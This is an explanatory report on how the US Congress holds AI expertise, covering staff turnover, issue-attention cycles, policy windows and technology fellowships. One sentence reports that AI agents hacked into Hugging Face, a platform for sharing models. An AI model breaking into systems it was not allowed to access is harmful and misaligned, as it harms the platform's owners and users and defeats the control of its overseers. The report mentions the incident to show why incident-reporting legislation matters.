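# Legislative staff, technology fellowships and policy entrepreneurs as carriers of AI risk expertise

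## Who holds AI expertise in a legislature, and why public attention matters

Members of a legislature vote on far more subjects than any of them can master, so they rely on other people for most of their technical knowledge. In the United States Congress, these include the aides whom members and committees hire, the researchers and lawyers of nonpartisan offices, specialists placed temporarily by fellowship programmes, and outside advocates who bring proposals already written. Artificial intelligence strains this arrangement because the technology changes within months, while a major law often takes years. Public interest in the risks of AI (help with weapons or cyberattacks, accidents with autonomous systems, and at the extreme a loss of human control) also comes in bursts, so someone has to retain what Congress learns during one burst until the next.

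### How attention rises and falls

The economist Anthony Downs gave the standard account of such bursts in 1972, in an essay on environmental politics called *Up and Down with Ecology*. The blog post Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reprints the core of it. Downs argued that public alarm about a domestic problem has surprisingly little to do with changes in the problem itself. Alarm runs through an "issue-attention cycle" of five stages, nearly always in this order:

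1. The pre-problem stage. Bad conditions exist and some experts or interest groups worry about them, but the public has not noticed.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. A dramatic event wakes the public, which also feels confident that government can fix the matter soon.
3. Realizing the cost of significant progress. People learn that a solution would take a great deal of money, and would take something away from groups (sometimes millions of people) who gain from things as they are.
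4. Gradual decline of intense public interest. Some people lose heart, some push the subject out of their minds, others get bored. By then another issue is usually entering its own second stage.
5. The post-problem stage. The issue passes into what Downs called "a twilight realm of lesser attention", with occasional revivals.

The last stage is not a return to the first, because programmes and agencies founded at the height of concern usually outlast it. Downs pointed to the Office of Economic Opportunity, which President Johnson's War on Poverty had created and which was still running in 1972, though on far too little money to end poverty. (It did not run much longer. Congress replaced it with a smaller agency in 1975 and abolished that one in 1981.)

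Downs relied on impressions rather than data. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested his idea by coding 2,071 events between March 1933 and July 1982 in which a federal organization was created, ended, or was replaced by a successor. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the five areas where they compared activity before and after the peak, it was 66 percent higher afterwards on average. This fits Downs's claim about persistence, though not in every case. Their "1970s" column runs to the middle of 1982, and after adjusting for the extra years, transportation had fewer events a year after its peak than in the 1940s or 1950s. Welfare and defense still fit the claim well. These counts also don't show how much the people inside the organizations still knew.

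Downs thought the problems likely to go through the cycle share three traits: only a minority suffers from them, the arrangements that cause the suffering benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and nothing about them is exciting enough to hold an audience. AI risk fits this list only partly. The companies that build powerful systems and the people who use them do benefit from what creates the danger. But the worst harms lie in the future, so hardly anyone suffers from them yet. The subject is also exciting, which probably helps explain why interest keeps coming back.

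Attention to AI risk among the public, press and lawmakers has peaked three times since 2014, judging by events rather than headline counts. The first peak, a small one, came in 2014 and 2015, with Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Attention then stayed low until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training the largest models, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman testified in the Senate, and Senate leaders held closed forums on AI. Washington's interest in catastrophic risk faded through 2024 and 2025. It rose sharply in September 2026, when current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that the companies' products posed existential risks. Within a week, several new bipartisan efforts to regulate AI had appeared, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment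 on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

### Proposals that wait for a window

Downs's subject was the public. For what goes on inside government, political scientists often start from John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe Kingdon's framework as an account of policymaking under ambiguity, when people can think about the same problem in more than one way. Kingdon pictured three streams that run largely apart from one another:

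- Problems. Officials come to see some condition as a problem that government should deal with, because of a disaster, a worrying statistic or complaints about an existing programme.
- Policies. Specialists, among them committee aides, civil servants, academics and lobbyists, write proposals, criticize them and revise them, often for years and often while nobody in power cares.
- Politics. Elections, the national mood and pressure from organized groups change what leaders are willing to do.

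A policy window is a short period when a recognized problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political mood coincide. A policy entrepreneur is a person who invests time, reputation or money in a proposal, waits for such a period, and then ties the proposal to whatever problem has everyone's attention. In Kingdon's example of urban mass transit, advocates of federal money for buses and subways kept nearly the same proposal but changed the reason for it. They first promoted it as a cure for traffic jams, then as a way to cut pollution when the environmental movement grew, and as a way to save energy after the oil shortages of the 1970s. It is much harder to establish how often policy entrepreneurs change the outcome and how often they are merely present when it changes.

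Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) argue that policy options have to exist in advance, because attention often jumps to a new problem before anyone can work them out from scratch. Many windows for major change open, but most close unused.

The events of September 2026 illustrate both points. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, already had proposals when the warnings came. They had published a framework for AI law in 2023 and filed a bill in 2025 to set up a federal programme for assessing AI systems, so they could write to congressional leaders and ask for a vote. Two House members, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, also had a bill requiring a human-operated "kill switch". The problem was vivid and the proposals were ready, but political support was missing. Solender reported that Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled no action on AI before the House left for a six-week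 recess, and President Trump was calling fears of an AI takeover a hoax.

### How a bill comes about, and how it dies

The idea for a bill can come from nearly anyone: a member, an aide, a federal agency, a company, an advocacy group, a constituent. Many of these people may help to write it, but only a member of Congress may introduce it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introducing a House Bill or Resolution* (2017). (The Research Service is Congress's own nonpartisan research body.)

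Aides commonly take the idea, or a rough draft from outside, to professional drafters. In the House, these drafters work in the Office of the Legislative Counsel, which had 68 attorneys in 2024, according to the Library of Congress' *A Congress.gov Interview with Wade Ballou* (2024), up from about 50 ten years earlier. House rules generally do not require members to use the office. By law, its attorneys must stay impartial on policy and keep what members and committees tell them confidential, as a lawyer would for a client, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Legislative Counsel* (2014). The Senate has its own Office of the Legislative Counsel, which dates from 1919.

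Negotiation over a bill begins before it is introduced. The sponsor's aides circulate the draft and change it to win cosponsors, preferably from both parties. Ballou, who headed the House drafting office in 2024, remarked that sometimes a bill "is conferenced before it is introduced", meaning that the House and Senate have already bargained over their differences. After a bill is introduced in the House, the Speaker refers it to one or more committees. In practice the Parliamentarian, the chamber's adviser on procedure, chooses the committees. Oleszek (2023) notes in *Introducing a House Bill or Resolution* that the Speaker follows the Parliamentarian's advice "in virtually every case". Committee aides then do much of the detailed bargaining, up to the markup, the session at which committee members amend the text and vote on it.

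After a bill clears its committee, party leaders control whether it gets time on the floor, and in the Senate it usually needs 60 votes. Both chambers must pass the same text. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Congress rarely reaches the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, so negotiators usually have to accommodate the president's position much earlier, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress*.

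Few bills go through the legislative stages in order. A proposal may sit in committee for a long time and then move suddenly because a crisis has made it relevant. Kingdon called this kind of opening a policy window.

Most bills never advance. A Congress lasts two years, and any bill that has not become law by the end dies. The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any AI bill still pending then will lose its number, its cosponsors and its progress in committee. The text and hearing transcripts survive, and a member of the 120th Congress may reintroduce the same text on the first day. But nobody has to record why a chairman objected to a particular section, or which company's lobbyist would accept a weaker version of it.

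### Who does the AI work

Four groups of people inside Congress might have AI expertise. The largest is personal staff, the aides each member hires. Petersen (2023), in *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, counted 6,680 of them in the House in 2023, or about 15 per office, of whom only about eight worked in Washington. These figures are approximate because they come from the House telephone directory. The Washington staff also answer mail, deal with reporters and keep the member's calendar, as Pontius and Bullock (2003) describe in *Congressional Staff*. That leaves only a handful of people to work on legislation, each covering many subjects.

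Committee staff are more specialized. They brief members, plan hearings, draft bills, amendments and reports, and keep in touch with their counterparts in the other chamber, officials and interest groups. Each party has its own aides on a committee, and the majority hires more of them. House committees employed 1,170 people in 2023, 38 percent fewer than in 1977. Almost all of that loss came in 1995, when Republicans took over the House and cut committee staff from 1,947 to 1,258, and the number has never recovered. The Committee on Energy and Commerce, which handles much technology legislation, had 88 people in 2023 to cover its entire remit, including health care and energy.

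Leadership staff work for the Speaker, the party leaders and the whips. The House has fewer than 200 of them, and they matter more for helping decide which bills get a vote than for what they know about AI. Support agencies are nonpartisan and work for Congress as a whole. They include the Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. Their analysts keep their jobs when the majority changes.

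AI expertise is scarce across this structure, and scarcest in members' own offices. In October, Irwin (2026) reported in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* that no House member appeared to directly employ an aide who worked only on AI. Each office has someone who handles AI questions, but, as Moran put it, "it's one of multiple things that that staffer has to handle". Most technical knowledge comes from committee aides, who prepare briefings that personal staff interpret and fit to their member's priorities. A change of majority therefore lets the other party choose most of the chamber's few AI specialists as well as the committee chairmen, a prospect Irwin raised for 2027.

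Moran, a Texas Republican, plans to add an AI fellow to his personal staff for the 120th Congress, alongside the aide who already handles legislation. This is partly because none of his committees gives him aides who work on the main AI bills. He sits on Ways and Means, which writes tax law, on Ethics, and on a select committee on China that has technology specialists but cannot send bills to the floor. Even so, at the end of June 2026 he introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches. About a month later, OpenAI revealed that AI agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Irwin judged Moran's bill the only one that would have forced the company to be open about the hack.

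One fellow among 441 House offices is a small addition, though others may follow. Outside programmes already supply some help. TechCongress placed 15 technologists in personal and committee offices in Congress in 2026, according to its *Where They're Serving*. They work on subjects ranging from AI to data privacy and energy policy, so their presence does not contradict Irwin's finding.

### What counts as institutional memory

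An office benefits from a specialist's knowledge while the specialist works there. Institutional memory is knowledge of past work (drafts, arguments, contacts, reasons for failure) that an institution can still use after the people who did the work have left. An aide may remember why a clause on testing AI models was dropped from a draft in 2023, but once the aide leaves, Congress keeps that knowledge only if the aide wrote it down, told a successor or still answers questions.

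Such memory can be held in people, documents or relationships, and the drafting offices are the clearest example of people holding it. Ballou joined the House office in 1983 and was still there 41 years later, and William Baird, the head of the Senate office, arrived in 1986. Few of the aides who handle AI will stay nearly that long. Long service in one office does not always mean long service on one subject. As its needs changed, the House office moved Ballou from foreign affairs to public lands and Native American issues, and then to tax in 1996. The duty of confidentiality also limits this kind of memory, because an attorney who knows why one member's bill failed cannot simply tell the next member who wants to try.

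Ballou told the Library of Congress that most of his draft files are now on Congress.gov, the public database of legislation, as bills and resolutions. When a request starts from an earlier public bill, the drafters download that version and work from it. Wording therefore passes easily from one Congress to the next, but mostly without the reasons for it.

Relationships are the hardest part of a staffer's expertise to see from outside. A committee aide who knows which Senate counterpart will bargain in good faith, and which agency lawyer will flag a problem early, can save months. These relationships may end when either person leaves their job, or they may survive, as when a former aide keeps answering questions after moving to a think tank.

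For AI risk, the question is how much of this memory comes from individuals, including aides, fellows, policy entrepreneurs, and members such as Hawley and Blumenthal who stay with a subject from one peak of public attention to the next. Bill text, networks and permanent agencies may instead hold most of it, and would hold it whoever left. A fair test is to take an AI proposal that came back after a period of low attention and ask whether it would have come back in usable form if one particular person had changed jobs in between.

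## How long congressional staff stay, and what is lost when they leave

If an AI proposal depends on one aide, it lasts about as long as that aide's job, and most jobs in Congress are short. The length of an aide's tenure depends on what is counted. Imagine an aide who joins a House office in January 2020 to answer the phones, takes over its AI work in January 2023, moves to a senator's office in January 2024 and becomes that senator's legislative director (the head of the policy team) in January 2026. At the end of 2026, this aide has spent one year in the post, three in the office, four working on AI and seven in Congress. The House member for whom the aide first worked on AI has been without that aide's knowledge for three years.

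Institutional memory depends most on how long aides have worked in Congress and how long they have covered their subject. These are also the hardest kinds of tenure to measure, because nearly everything known about staff turnover comes from official pay records, which list names, titles and salaries. The records may spell the same aide's name differently, and they don't show which subjects an aide covers.

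### Time in a post, in Congress and in an office

The Congressional Research Service has figures for how long congressional staff had been in their posts, but they stop in 2016. It used House pay records from October 2000 onward to calculate how long everyone with a given title in a member's office had held it without a break, as of 31 March each year from 2006 to 2016. Companion reports did the same for senators' offices and Senate committees. The table gives the median for each job in years.

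| Position | House members' offices | Senators' offices | Senate committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative correspondent | 0.8 | 1.0 | – |
| Legislative assistant | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Counsel | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Legislative director | 1.7 | 2.1 | – |
| Chief of staff | 2.8 | 2.5 | – |
| Professional staff member | – | – | 2.3 |
| Staff director (majority) | – | – | 1.5 |
| Staff director (minority) | – | – | 1.2 |

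Legislative assistants handle most policy subjects in a personal office, and one of them usually covers AI. In the House, 41 percent had held the post for less than a year and only 5 percent for five years or more. Professional staff members, the committees' policy specialists, stay longer. On Senate committees, 28 percent had held the post for at least five years. The directors above them turned over faster.

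Short stays were already normal in 2006, and most of these medians held steady or rose over the following decade. In House members' offices, median tenure stayed about the same for 13 of 16 job titles and rose for the other three. In senators' offices, it rose for ten of 18. Petersen and Eckman (2016), in *Staff Tenure in Selected Positions in House Committees, 2006-2016*, found increases of six months or more in nine of 13 committee jobs. On Senate committees, tenure rose for four titles and fell for four, including staff director.

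The figures are old, and they are rough for two other reasons. First, they count time in the current job, which starts again at zero with every promotion, so an aide who is promoted often can look like a newcomer for a decade. Second, a count taken on one day catches people partway through their time in the job, which makes stays look shorter, but it also misses many people who came and went between one March and the next, which makes stays look longer. These last two errors would cancel exactly if everyone had the same chance of leaving each month, but in real offices that chance varies.

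The usual source on staff members' total time in Congress is the Congressional Capacity Surveys of 2017 and 2019, which together reached nearly 800 staff. Furnas and LaPira, in *Congressional Brain Drain*, put the average at 3.1 years. That is well above the median time in most posts, partly because people change posts without leaving Congress and partly because a few veterans raise the average. About a third of legislative staff had not yet worked through one full two-year Congress. Forty-three percent of staff expected to leave by the end of the current Congress, and 65 percent within five years.

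Furnas and LaPira also tested staff knowledge and found that, in both chambers, those who had spent longer in Congress knew more about its procedures and about important policy topics, regardless of their assignments. Years in Congress are therefore a fair measure of general competence but a poor one of AI knowledge. The average legislative aide in the surveys worked on between two and six issue areas every day.

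LegiStorm, a company that tracks congressional staff and their pay, measures staff turnover. In 2021, 55 percent more House staff left than in 2020, making it the worst year for turnover since at least 2001, according to The Hill's *House staff turnover highest in 20 years* (2022). The next year was the second worst, according to LegiStorm's *Despite improvement, last year's staff turnover was still among the House's worst*. Its index covers full-time permanent staff and weights each departure by salary, so losing a chief of staff counts for more than losing a staff assistant.

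For 2025, LegiStorm (2026) put its turnover index at 0.72 for the House and 0.29 for the Senate. These figures are not percentages of staff, but the wide gap between the chambers suggests that an aide who handles AI is more likely to stay in a senator's office than in a House member's. Republican House offices had nearly 75 percent more turnover than Democratic ones, much of it from moves into the executive branch after Donald Trump's return to the presidency. The index probably overstates what Congress as a whole loses, because an aide who moves from one congressional office to another presumably counts as a loss to the first.

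### Interns in place of junior aides

Turnover figures for permanent staff leave out the rise in paid interns. In 2019 Congress created a fund that let every personal office pay its interns, and House offices hired a great many. Omar Awan, who spent more than 22 years in the House's administrative office, now runs HillClimbers, a website that turns the House's pay statements into career data. His *When Interns Become Infrastructure* counts more than 5,750 interns in members' offices during 2025. Most stayed a few months, so their share of the workforce is a better measure than the headcount. Interns and other temporary staff accounted for about 19 percent of the workforce, almost as much as legislative staff, at about 21 percent.

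Over roughly the same years, the number of permanent junior jobs in House offices fell by about 16 percent, from 1,883 staff assistants, legislative correspondents and legislative aides in 2016 to 1,574 in 2025. Awan attributes much of this to office budgets that have stayed flat since 2023 while costs have risen.

Interns don't negotiate AI bills, so losing them will take years to affect AI expertise in Congress. A staff assistant can be a legislative assistant three years later and a committee specialist some time after that. Only 13 percent of people who have interned in the House since 2009 stayed on or came back. That figure excludes former interns who went to the Senate, and recent interns have had little time to return, but even if the rate were twice as high, Congress would still lose most of what interns learn.

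House managers mostly can't see patterns in staff turnover. In *Testimony of Omar Awan*, Awan (2026) told House appropriators in March that members and staff have no shared picture of how salaries progress over a career or where offices tend to lose people. Each office sets its own pay and staffing year by year.

### Why members spend less on legislative work

Turnover would matter less if each office had several people working on policy, but House members have moved away from this since the 1990s. In *Partisan Competition and the Decline in Legislative Capacity among Congressional Offices*, Crosson, Furnas and colleagues (2021) assembled about 236,000 quarterly payroll records covering 120,000 staff in 1,090 members' offices from 1993 to 2014. Because job titles don't reliably show what people do, they used the *Congressional Yellow Book*, a directory of who handles which subjects, to sort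 staff by main responsibility. They counted anyone with a policy portfolio as legislative staff, even a press secretary.

The median congressional office spent 27.1 percent of its allowance on legislative staff in 1995–96 and 18.3 percent in 2013–14. Members put most of the growth in their allowances elsewhere, and when Congress cut allowances after 2010, members cut legislative staff and largely spared the people who deal with constituents and the press. Median spending on legislative staff fell by about $90,000 from its peak in 2009–10.

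There are two obvious explanations. The first is that the Republicans who took the House in 1995 wanted a smaller government. Besides making the committee cuts that year, they abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, and Republican members might have cut their own policy teams for the same reason. The second explanation applies to both parties. Control of the House has been in doubt at almost every election since 1994, so leaders write the major bills themselves, and members gain more from good press staff than from a policy expert whose draft will not advance.

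Members of both parties shifted money away from legislative work, and they continued under majorities of both parties. If conservative hostility were the cause, only Republican offices should have done this, and the trend should have stopped when Democrats held the House from 2007 to 2011. Long-serving members made the shift within their own offices, and new members went further than those they replaced. Crosson and colleagues also interviewed more than 60 current and former members and senior staff, who described the same change in both parties. A former Republican member close to Speaker Newt Gingrich recalled Gingrich's advice to leave families at home and campaign there every weekend: "Legislatively—for the good of Congress—it was a disaster."

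This is good evidence against blaming one party for what happened in members' own offices, though Republicans alone did make the committee cuts. The payroll data end in 2014. Awan's figure of 21 percent for legislative staff in 2025 isn't comparable and so doesn't show a slight recovery, because he counts shares of the workforce, while Crosson and colleagues counted shares of the whole office budget.

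If the second explanation is right, members' choices about policy staff have been a sensible response to a House in which few members write law. They will probably hire AI specialists only when they expect AI bills to reach the floor, and they have little reason to hire them during long stretches of low public attention.

### What an experienced aide is worth

Whether aides' departures matter depends on what experienced aides achieve. *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues, 2018) used data from 1997 to 2014 to compare the experience of House members' legislative staff with how far the members' bills advanced.

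They measured success with the Legislative Effectiveness Score, which Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman had devised earlier. For each member and each Congress, it counts how many of the member's bills reached each of five points:

- introduction
- any action in committee
- action beyond committee
- passage by the House
- enactment into law

The Legislative Effectiveness Score counts a member's bills at five stages, from introduction to enactment, with separate counts for commemorative bills (such as those naming post offices), substantive bills, and bills that are both substantive and significant. These fifteen counts are combined into one score, scaled so that the average member in each Congress gets 1. One extra point is worth about as much as getting one more major bill enacted. The score leaves out amendments, behind-the-scenes work and success in blocking other members' bills. These omissions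 are serious for AI, because a clause that an aide persuades another member to put into a larger bill adds nothing to the score of the aide's own boss.

For the average member, the legislative staff's total experience made little difference. Five more years of combined experience was associated with a rise of about 0.03 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.11, meaning that if experience had no effect, chance alone would produce a result at least this large about 11 times in 100). Leaving out committee chairs brought the estimate even closer to zero.

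Among committee chairs, by contrast, an increase of one standard deviation in staff experience, about seven and a half years across the team, went with a score one point higher. Chairs already average 4.66, because they control which bills their committee takes up, and experienced aides apparently help them use that power.

For first-term members too, five more years of total staff experience was associated with a score about 11 percent higher, with an uncertainty range from just above zero to 21 percent. The benefit was similar in the second term and then faded. Yet first-term members, who could use experienced aides most, had staff with an average of 6.4 years of combined experience, less than half the 13.3 years in other offices.

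Members whose longest-serving legislative aide had five more years' experience in Congress scored 17 percent higher. The gain was 14 percent for members who chaired nothing and 36 percent for chairs. Neither the number of legislative staff nor the money spent on them had a detectable effect. In 2013–14 the longest-serving legislative aide in an average office had seven years' experience, several times the median time in post, so a typical office had one person with some institutional memory and several others who were learning the job.

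The causal claim is weaker than the numbers make it appear. For most of their results, Crosson and colleagues compared each member with the same member in other years, which rules out the objection that ambitious legislators hire better people. It can't rule out that a member who decides to push a big bill in a particular term makes a special effort to keep a veteran staffer. First-term members can't be compared with themselves in this way because each has only one first term, so ambition may explain part of the result for them.

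Most members who sponsor AI bills are not committee chairs. Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who is adding an AI fellow to his staff, entered the House in 2023 and is finishing his second term. Experienced staff seem to help members most in their first two terms. After that, on this evidence, he would gain more from keeping one able person for a long time than from adding several.

### When the member leaves

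Aides work for a particular member, and their office closes when that member leaves. Fong, Lowande and Rauh (2024), in *Expertise acquisition in Congress*, compiled pay records for both chambers and checked, for every election from 2010 to 2018, how many of the staff on the payroll in the election year still worked anywhere in Congress at the end of the following year. In the median office, 68.0 percent remained if the member had won, 39.1 percent if the member had retired and 30.0 percent if the member had lost. Retention during the election year hardly differed between the three groups (84.2, 80.0 and 81.8 percent), so the gap opened after the offices closed.

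Staff of defeated members may have been likely to leave anyway, perhaps because weak members also run unhappy offices. To check this, Fong and colleagues looked at races from 2014 to 2018 in which the sitting member got between 45 and 55 percent of the vote, where winning or losing is partly luck. Aides to the narrow losers had 56 percent higher odds of leaving Congress the next year than aides to the narrow winners. (Odds here are the chance of leaving divided by the chance of staying.) Defeat therefore does make aides more likely to leave, but the effect is much smaller than the medians suggest, which imply odds of having left about five times as high after a defeat. The two measures cover different staff over different periods, and Fong and colleagues call the close-race estimate conservative.

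With these rates one can estimate how much of Congress's knowledge of an AI bill lasts from one peak of public attention to the next. Suppose ten aides in personal offices worked on an AI bill in 2023 and were still on the payroll in 2024. They go through the election of November 2024, which Fong and colleagues' method would follow to the end of 2025, and then the election of November 2026, followed to the end of 2027. Multiplying the rates gives:

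| What happens to the aides' bosses | Aides left at end of 2025 | Aides left at end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Win in 2024 and again in 2026 | 6.8 | 4.6 |
| Retire in 2024; new bosses win in 2026 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Lose in 2024; new bosses win in 2026 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Lose in 2024; new bosses lose in 2026 | 3.0 | 0.9 |

If 68 percent of staff stay through each election, fewer than half of a group of 10 remain after two elections, even when nothing goes wrong (10 × 0.68 × 0.68 ≈ 4.6). At that rate, half of any group is gone in a little under four years, roughly the time between the 2023 peak in attention to AI and the peak of September 2026. The rate also implies that about 62 percent leave within five years, close to the 65 percent who told the Congressional Capacity Surveys they planned to.

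The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The ten aides behave like the staff of a median office, although AI aides may well be in more demand than their colleagues.
- An aide who survived the first election is as likely to survive the second as anybody else. Fong and colleagues' data give some reason for doubt, since staff in senior posts left Congress faster than others once pay was taken into account.
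- Rates from 2010–2018 still apply. House turnover in 2021 and 2022 was worse than in any of those years, which would make the numbers too high.
- Defeat has the large effect that the medians imply. With the close-race estimate instead, about four aides would remain after a loss and then a win, rather than two.
- Nobody loses a job for other reasons, such as a new majority replacing a committee's staff.

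"Remaining" staff also include anyone who still works in Congress, even if they now handle another issue, such as farm policy. The number who still handle AI must be smaller, possibly much smaller.

When an average of two or four of the ten aides remain, Congress as a whole probably still has someone who remembers the bill, but a particular office may not. If the aides work in ten separate offices and whether one leaves doesn't affect the others, there is about a 90 percent chance that at least one is still in Congress at the end of 2027, even in the lose-then-win case. But any given aide has a less than even chance of still being there, even with a boss who keeps winning, and a new aide in another office has no easy way to find out who remains.

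Congress will lose more staff knowledge after the 2026 election than after most elections. By April, 56 House members had announced that they would step down, the most in over three decades, according to Brookings' *House retirement wave signals deep institutional frustration* (2026). At about 15 aides an office, they employ some 840 people. If these aides follow the earlier pattern, about 330 will still work in Congress at the end of 2027, compared with about 570 if their bosses had stayed and won. Roughly half of the aides work in the members' districts and have little to do with legislation, so the extra loss in Washington is perhaps 120 people.

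### Whether outside employers bid AI expertise away

Fong and colleagues were interested in why an aide would become an expert, more than in turnover itself. They drew on the economist Gary Becker, who classified skills by whether other employers would pay for them. General expertise, such as typing or good business writing, is useful to many employers. Workers will acquire it at their own expense because it earns them a better job or a raise, but an employer then has to pay more to keep them. Congress-specific expertise, such as knowing the House ethics rules, is worth little elsewhere. An aide gains less from learning it because the boss doesn't have to outbid other employers, so the boss must bear part of the cost, usually by giving the aide time off to learn. Most skills fall between these two types.

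Because it is hard to count every outside job that might use a skill, Fong and colleagues inferred from staff behavior whether expertise is general or specific to Congress. Aides whose jobs are at risk should rush to learn a general skill but not a Congress-specific one. Aides who have a general skill should leave Congress sooner, while those with a Congress-specific one should stay longer.

They applied this to training in oversight, the work of investigating the executive branch. Three nonprofits had kept records of 82 free seminars and two-day courses from 2011 to 2021. Offices sent an average of 0.025 staff to each event, and 0.015 fewer during the member's final term, when jobs were insecure. Staff who showed interest in the training left Congress at a rate about 30 percent lower than other staff. Both results suggest that oversight expertise is specific to Congress.

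The supporting tests were weaker. More House staff attended when the chamber was on a break and they were less busy, but the difference was only marginally significant, and Senate staff showed no such pattern. Staff who attended stayed no longer than staff who had only expressed interest, so the training may have attracted people who already meant to stay. Fong and colleagues point out that this also fits their conclusion, because a skill that other employers valued would have attracted people who planned to leave as well.

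They did not study AI, but they suggested that substantive policy expertise "might be general". AI expertise probably is, at least in part. An aide who handles AI learns how the models work and fail, and AI companies, consultancies, think tanks and federal agencies would all pay for that knowledge. The aide also learns the arguments over each proposal, which those employers value when they want to influence Congress. But knowing how a particular chairman bargains, or what the drafting office needs before it can start work, is useful almost only to people who deal with Congress.

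If this is right, reformers face a different problem with AI than with oversight. Aides will study AI without much prompting, even when their bosses are about to lose, so training them will be easier than keeping them. Outside demand for these aides probably also rises at the same time as public attention, since companies hire policy staff when they expect legislation. A peak in attention would therefore produce new experts in Congress and draw them away before the next peak. A proper test would match attendance at AI courses with pay records, as Fong and colleagues did for oversight, but nobody seems to have published one.

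The available evidence is indirect. LegiStorm counted a record 866 moves from Congress into lobbying in 2025, up 60 percent from 2024 and above the previous high of 777 in 2007. The total includes former members as well as staff, and LegiStorm warns that it may still change. Only 125 lobbyists moved from lobbying to Congress. Part of the jump is cyclical, because people tend to wait until after a presidential election to move. The count covers every subject, so it can't show how many of the 866 knew anything about AI.

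Staff also leave for work other than lobbying. House members and committees alone employed about 7,850 people in 2023. Even if all 866 had come from the House, they would be about one in nine of those staff, and their share of all congressional staff is lower. Furnas and LaPira report that 40 to 45 percent of staff in the Congressional Capacity Surveys saw the private sector as their next step, and about half of those wanted to lobby.

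It is not clear that low pay drives staff away. The median salary in 2025 was $70,882 in House offices and $80,215 in the Senate, and AI developers can offer far more. But Brant (2024), in *Polarization and the Ties That Bind*, asked staff in the Congress of 2017–18 whether they meant to leave and checked twelve months later whether they had. She concluded that polarization, through its effect on job satisfaction, made them more likely to leave, and that low pay did not. Her survey predates the market for AI policy staff, so it is weak evidence about that group, but it suggests that matching outside offers would not be enough to keep everyone.

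The aides who go into lobbying seem to be among the more productive ones. Shepherd and You, in *Exit Strategy*, found that members get more legislation done when they employ staff who later become lobbyists, especially during those staffers' last terms in Congress. They think these aides are showing future employers what they can do. One would expect this of general expertise, because the prospect of an outside job makes the aide work harder, and Congress benefits until the aide leaves.

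Rules meant to slow the movement of staff into lobbying can make the problem worse. A 2007 law bars senior aides who become lobbyists from contacting their old employers in Congress for a year, but only if they earned at least 75 percent of a member's salary. Elisa Wirsching found that staff arranged to earn less than that to keep their lobbying careers open, according to Poliscidata's *Postemployment Ban Prompts Staff To Sort Into Lower-Paid Jobs*. The law therefore gives some of the aides Congress would most like to keep a reason to avoid higher pay that might persuade them to stay.

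Some of what a departing aide knows goes out of date faster than the rest. Knowledge of the AI models of 2023 is nearly useless by the end of 2026, and a replacement can learn about the current ones from scratch. The unwritten history of failed drafts is as useful as ever, and a replacement can't look it up. Outside employers probably pay most for the knowledge of AI models, but they also get the history of failed drafts.

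Congress still consults former aides who have become lobbyists. Furnas and LaPira think members rely more and more on lobbyists because they cannot keep knowledge in their own offices. Michael Beckel of Issue One, which campaigns for open government, told Roll Call in *Can knowledge be power?* that lobbyists can gain undue influence when a member's office has little institutional knowledge. A former aide who now lobbies for an AI developer could tell a new staffer why a testing requirement failed three years earlier, but the staffer would have to guess what the lobbyist might have left out to suit the client.

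## How placement fellowships put technologists in Congress, and who pays for them

A congressional office that cannot keep an AI specialist on staff can host one through a placement fellowship. These programmes select and train specialists and place them for a limited time in a government office or think tank, often paying them from outside funds. A House member with about eight aides in Washington and a flat budget has good reason to accept a technologist for free. But a fellow's advice raises much the same question about outside influence as a lobbyist's, since somebody outside Congress pays for it.

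### From application to last day

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, places experts in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reprints its call for the 2027 cohort, which describes the selection and training. Candidates answer written questions, have interviews, provide references and do a short paid work test. Applications closed on 30 August 2026, and Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November. Fellows train part-time and online from January to March 2027 while keeping their jobs. They learn how the federal government works, practise writing memos, and finish with a weekend in Washington.

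Matching runs through April and May. Fellows choose which offices to approach, and Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. Horizon reports a matching rate of nearly 100 percent. Most fellows start in the summer, when Horizon begins paying them. The base salary is $130,000 for someone with three years' relevant experience or a PhD, and $190,000 or more for a senior fellow, who typically has at least 12 years of experience. Both groups serve 12 months and may renew for a second term. Junior fellows, mostly recent graduates, have a base salary of $78,000, serve six months and can go only to think tanks. The host organization supervises and directs each fellow's work.

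Pay of $130,000 is nearly twice the median salary in House offices, though the gap with a policy aide's pay is smaller because that median includes receptionists and district staff. In 2023, when most fellows earned $105,000, Horizon's co-founder Remco Zwetsloot said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* that a fellowship shouldn't pay so much that it attracts people who would refuse a government salary afterwards.

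TechCongress (2026) describes a different sequence for its fellows, all of whom go to Congress. Sixteen arrived in Washington in January without a host office. They spent three weeks on committee jurisdictions, memo writing and hearing planning, and visited the Congressional Research Service. After a launch event for interested offices on 29 January, they interviewed through February and March.

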